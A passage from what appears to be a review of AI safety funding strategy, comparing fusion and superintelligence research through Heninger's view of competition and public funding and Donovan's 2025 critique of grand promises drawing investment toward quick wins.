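This disagreement matters to safety funders because a race leaves less time for research. If companies slowed down, the long project in the earlier example would become more attractive. But Heninger also wonders whether cooperation reduced public funding for fusion, since governments are more attentive when they are trying to beat a rival. Competition could therefore bring in money for building AI while leaving less time to make it safe.

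*What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (Donovan, 2025) compares the promises made about fusion with those made about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Donovan, a longtime supporter of fusion and former White House science official, hears people in both fields promise that a transformation is one more round of investment away. He thinks superintelligence is the less well-defined goal, because nobody knows how to measure it.

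Donovan's complaint combines the two preferences. He says grand promises attract the money, which then goes to quick wins while the hard engineering problems are underfunded. That could happen in safety research as well, but he is writing about investment in AI development and gives no evidence about safety grants. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, for example, does not fit the pattern.
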